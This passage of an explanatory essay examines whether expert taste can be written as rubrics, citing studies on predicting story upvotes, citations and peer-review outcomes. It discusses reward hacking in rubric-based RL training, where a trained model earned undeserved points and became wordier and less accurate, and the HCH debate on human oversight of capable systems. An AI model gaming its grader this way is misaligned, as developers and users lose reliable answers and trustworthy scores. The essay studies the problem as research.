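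But no expert wrote a rubric for the study. Programs proposed the criteria or took them from a collection of 53,413 that people had published in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. An interviewer who asked an editor about a particular story might have found better ones. So the gap measures what these criteria missed, not what editors or reviewers are unable to say.

Two people read 50 texts per task with especially large gaps and looked for what the texts had in common. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea, but often found it hard to describe these qualities further. Even a fuller description might not be enough. Spangher and colleagues cite research by Daniel Ho, a member of their team, in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60 percent of the time. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement,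 but adding rules did not.

The directly trained model may also have used features that have nothing to do with quality. For the story task, the researchers identified 70 suspect features, such as how often the writer started a new line, and removed their influence from the model's scores. The AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the criteria's 0.665. But the corrected model stayed ahead of the criteria in only three of the 13 tasks they tested this way, and in one of those by just 0.005. The correction is severe and can remove real differences in quality, since a longer story may be better partly because it is longer. Spangher and colleagues regard the other ten results as uninformative for this reason, which is fair, but it means this test can't show whether the original gaps in those tasks reflect quality.

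Even for stories, timing accounts for part of the gap. The time and order in which people posted their stories predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than any model that read the stories. Among stories posted at a similar point in the order, the gap was about 30 percent smaller. The directly trained model may have learned to recognise signs of an early post.

For citations, some of the missing information was about other papers. When the researchers gave the criteria model data on how well the most similar papers had done, the gap shrank by 46 percent. A researcher could easily explain that the field has already published ten papers like this one, but the rubric can't show it because its criteria describe only the paper being judged.

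The researchers also had the language model that scored the criteria predict directly whether a paper would be highly cited. Its predictions had an AUC of 0.835, far above the 0.724 from checks and criteria, so it evidently used information that its scores on separate criteria had left out. Spangher and colleagues don't count this as articulation, because a "yes" or "no" gives no reason. For stories, direct prediction did worse than the criteria.

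They acknowledge that they ruled out some alternative explanations but did not show that what remains is the kind of tacit knowledge a person has.

### Popularity and prejudice

Two of the largest gaps concern upvotes and citations, which are poor measures of expertise. Spangher and colleagues note that citations measure attention. Researchers who cite a paper are often experts, but they may cite it because it is well known or because they think it is wrong. The criteria that predicted citations also correlated only weakly (0.47) with those that predicted which papers organisers chose for spotlight talks. A model that has learned to predict citations may therefore not have learned to recognise good research.

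Experts' selections had smaller gaps on average, but this doesn't show that experts' taste is easier to write down. One task was to predict which very short stories would appear on a yearly list of the best 50. The directly trained model scored only 0.593 and the criteria 0.605, so the gap was zero. Since neither predicted the editors' choices well, the lack of a gap is weak evidence that the editors could explain them.

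An accepted answer isn't always correct. In the mathematics task, programs that checked correctness predicted which answer the questioner would accept with an AUC of at most 0.55, compared with about 0.65 for criteria such as a brief, clear argument. Most of the competing answers may have been correct, so that questioners chose between them on clarity. Even so, a model trained on these choices could learn that a clear, confident argument matters more than a valid one.

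Unidiomatic English with grammatical slips was one of the suspect features most closely related to acceptance in the peer-review data. A model trained directly on reviewers' decisions could learn to mark down people who write in a second language. When the researchers removed the influence of this and 42 other features, the model's AUC fell from 0.777 to 0.654, slightly below the 0.668 achieved with the written criteria. What looked like reviewers' unstated taste may have been largely prejudice or fashion, although the correction could also have removed some real signs of quality.

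Someone who objected to the line "deduct points for unidiomatic English" in a rubric could delete it, but nobody can object to a similar rule in a directly trained model without knowing that the model has learned it. Spangher and colleagues tried to describe what their models used beyond the criteria by reading texts with large gaps and by examining features inside the model. None of their descriptions closed more than 0.025 of the gap. Removing a known bias is also difficult. In one task, they erased a feature from the model's internal representation until a simple program could no longer detect it, but a more flexible program still recovered it with an AUC of 0.96.

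Developers could use written criteria for the final score and the directly trained model to find cases where the criteria may be missing something. An expert could then read the texts where the two scores differ and decide whether the model's score reflects a strength in the text or a prejudice. This would take more of the experts' time, and they might not be able to tell which it was.

### What models learn from a rubric

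A rubric can also misdirect training by omitting criteria that anyone could have written down. Mahmoud and colleagues used automatically generated rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. Three stronger models then compared its answers from before and after training.

With a weak grader, the model learned to earn points it didn't deserve. For instance, the grader might accept one fact when two were required, or give credit for a claim the answer only implied. During the model's medical training, the share of newly earned points that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

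Better grading did not solve the whole problem. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the three judges preferred the trained model's answers to 85.8 percent of the questions when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers to 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, the judges' ratings changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
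| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6 percent was for avoiding faults or getting facts right. The model therefore scored higher by writing more, even if the additions were irrelevant or false. HealthBench, a set of medical rubrics written by doctors, was less lopsided, with about 76 percent for things to include and 23 percent for errors and faults to avoid.

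These results come from one training run for each combination of subject and grader, and the judges were language models. The link with the rubrics' balance is also only a correlation. Still, conciseness and correctness aren't tacit, and people writing a medical rubric could easily ask for both, so much of the damage probably came from what they forgot or found hard to check. Listing every way an answer can go wrong is harder than listing the facts it should contain.

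Several papers try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the grader's score as the sum of an answer's true quality, the grader's biases and random noise. A grader that favours long or flattering answers, for example, will reward a model for becoming wordier or more flattering. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step. The model should then gain less from tricks such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, which satisfies "well-organized" whatever the answer says. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, while keeping the original rubric's intended requirements.

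Revising criteria, unlike dropping them, can add one that nobody has written, but only if someone or something recognises the error. If the grader can't detect that a story has no voice of its own, it won't add a criterion for voice.

### Oversight by people reasoning in writing

An older dispute in AI alignment concerns whether people could oversee a capable system by breaking its work into written steps. In 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano described an idealised procedure called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answering a question can put smaller questions to a machine, which answers exactly as that person would if they had access to the same machine. The machine therefore acts as a copy of the person, and each copy can consult further copies. To assess a long proof, for example, one copy might divide it into sections, and others might check individual lines.

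The hope is that a group could understand a system that no single person could. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks whether large enough teams can carry out any kind of reasoning, or whether some kinds work but are fundamentally beyond human understanding. He wants HCH to be better informed than any simpler computation it oversees, so that we would trust HCH's answer even after learning what the computation believed. Otherwise the computation might have important information that HCH lacks, such as that a supposedly original novel copies an obscure book.

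*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that some reasoning may depend on intuitions that written steps can't reproduce. Its example is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who recorded nearly 3,900 results, many of them new. Someone once asked him about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. He had to find *n* and the house *x* for which the house numbers to the left add up to the same total as those to the right. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, made of repeatedly nested fractions, which solved the problem for streets of every length. He said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and then it came to him.

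According to the post, other mathematicians can check such results step by step but probably could not have found them in the same way.

One reply under *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* argues that the flashes of insight are exaggerated. Setting the two totals equal gives

x² = n(n + 1) ÷ 2

which we can rearrange as

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1

This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians have long solved with continued fractions. The answer is house 204 on a street of 288 houses. The commenter thinks an experienced mathematician could spot the connection within a minute, and Ramanujan had spent years on continued fractions. The mathematician Bruce Berndt, who proved every theorem in Ramanujan's early notebooks, also believed that Ramanujan had worked out each step. The commenter concludes that anyone who could imitate today's best mathematicians could imitate Ramanujan.

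This makes Ramanujan less mysterious, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, which applies to those mathematicians too. The derivation takes two lines once someone thinks of Pell's equation. Learning to recognise that the equation might help takes years of practice, and reading the two lines doesn't teach it. The solution to the windmill problem also leaves out how to recognise which idea might help.

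However, HCH only requires people to write down their questions and answers, not all the intuitions behind them, so a copy that recognises Pell's equation can suggest it. HCH has difficulty with intuitions that the person being copied has never acquired. A model trained on millions of readers' votes may recognise a promising story by features no individual has noticed, and consulting more copies of the same person won't supply that experience.

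Another commenter thinks the copies could still plausibly study the model and work out what it does, but doubts that it would be quick. Christiano assumes that if a system takes *N* steps, HCH can outdo it with a budget of *kN*, where *k* is fairly small. Understanding an unfamiliar method could take far longer and might require new mathematics. The commenter suggests a weaker rule for using HCH to screen computations for danger, which is to reject any that HCH can't understand within *kN* steps. That would be safer, but it might reject a theorem-prover that reasoned like Ramanujan, even if all its theorems were true.
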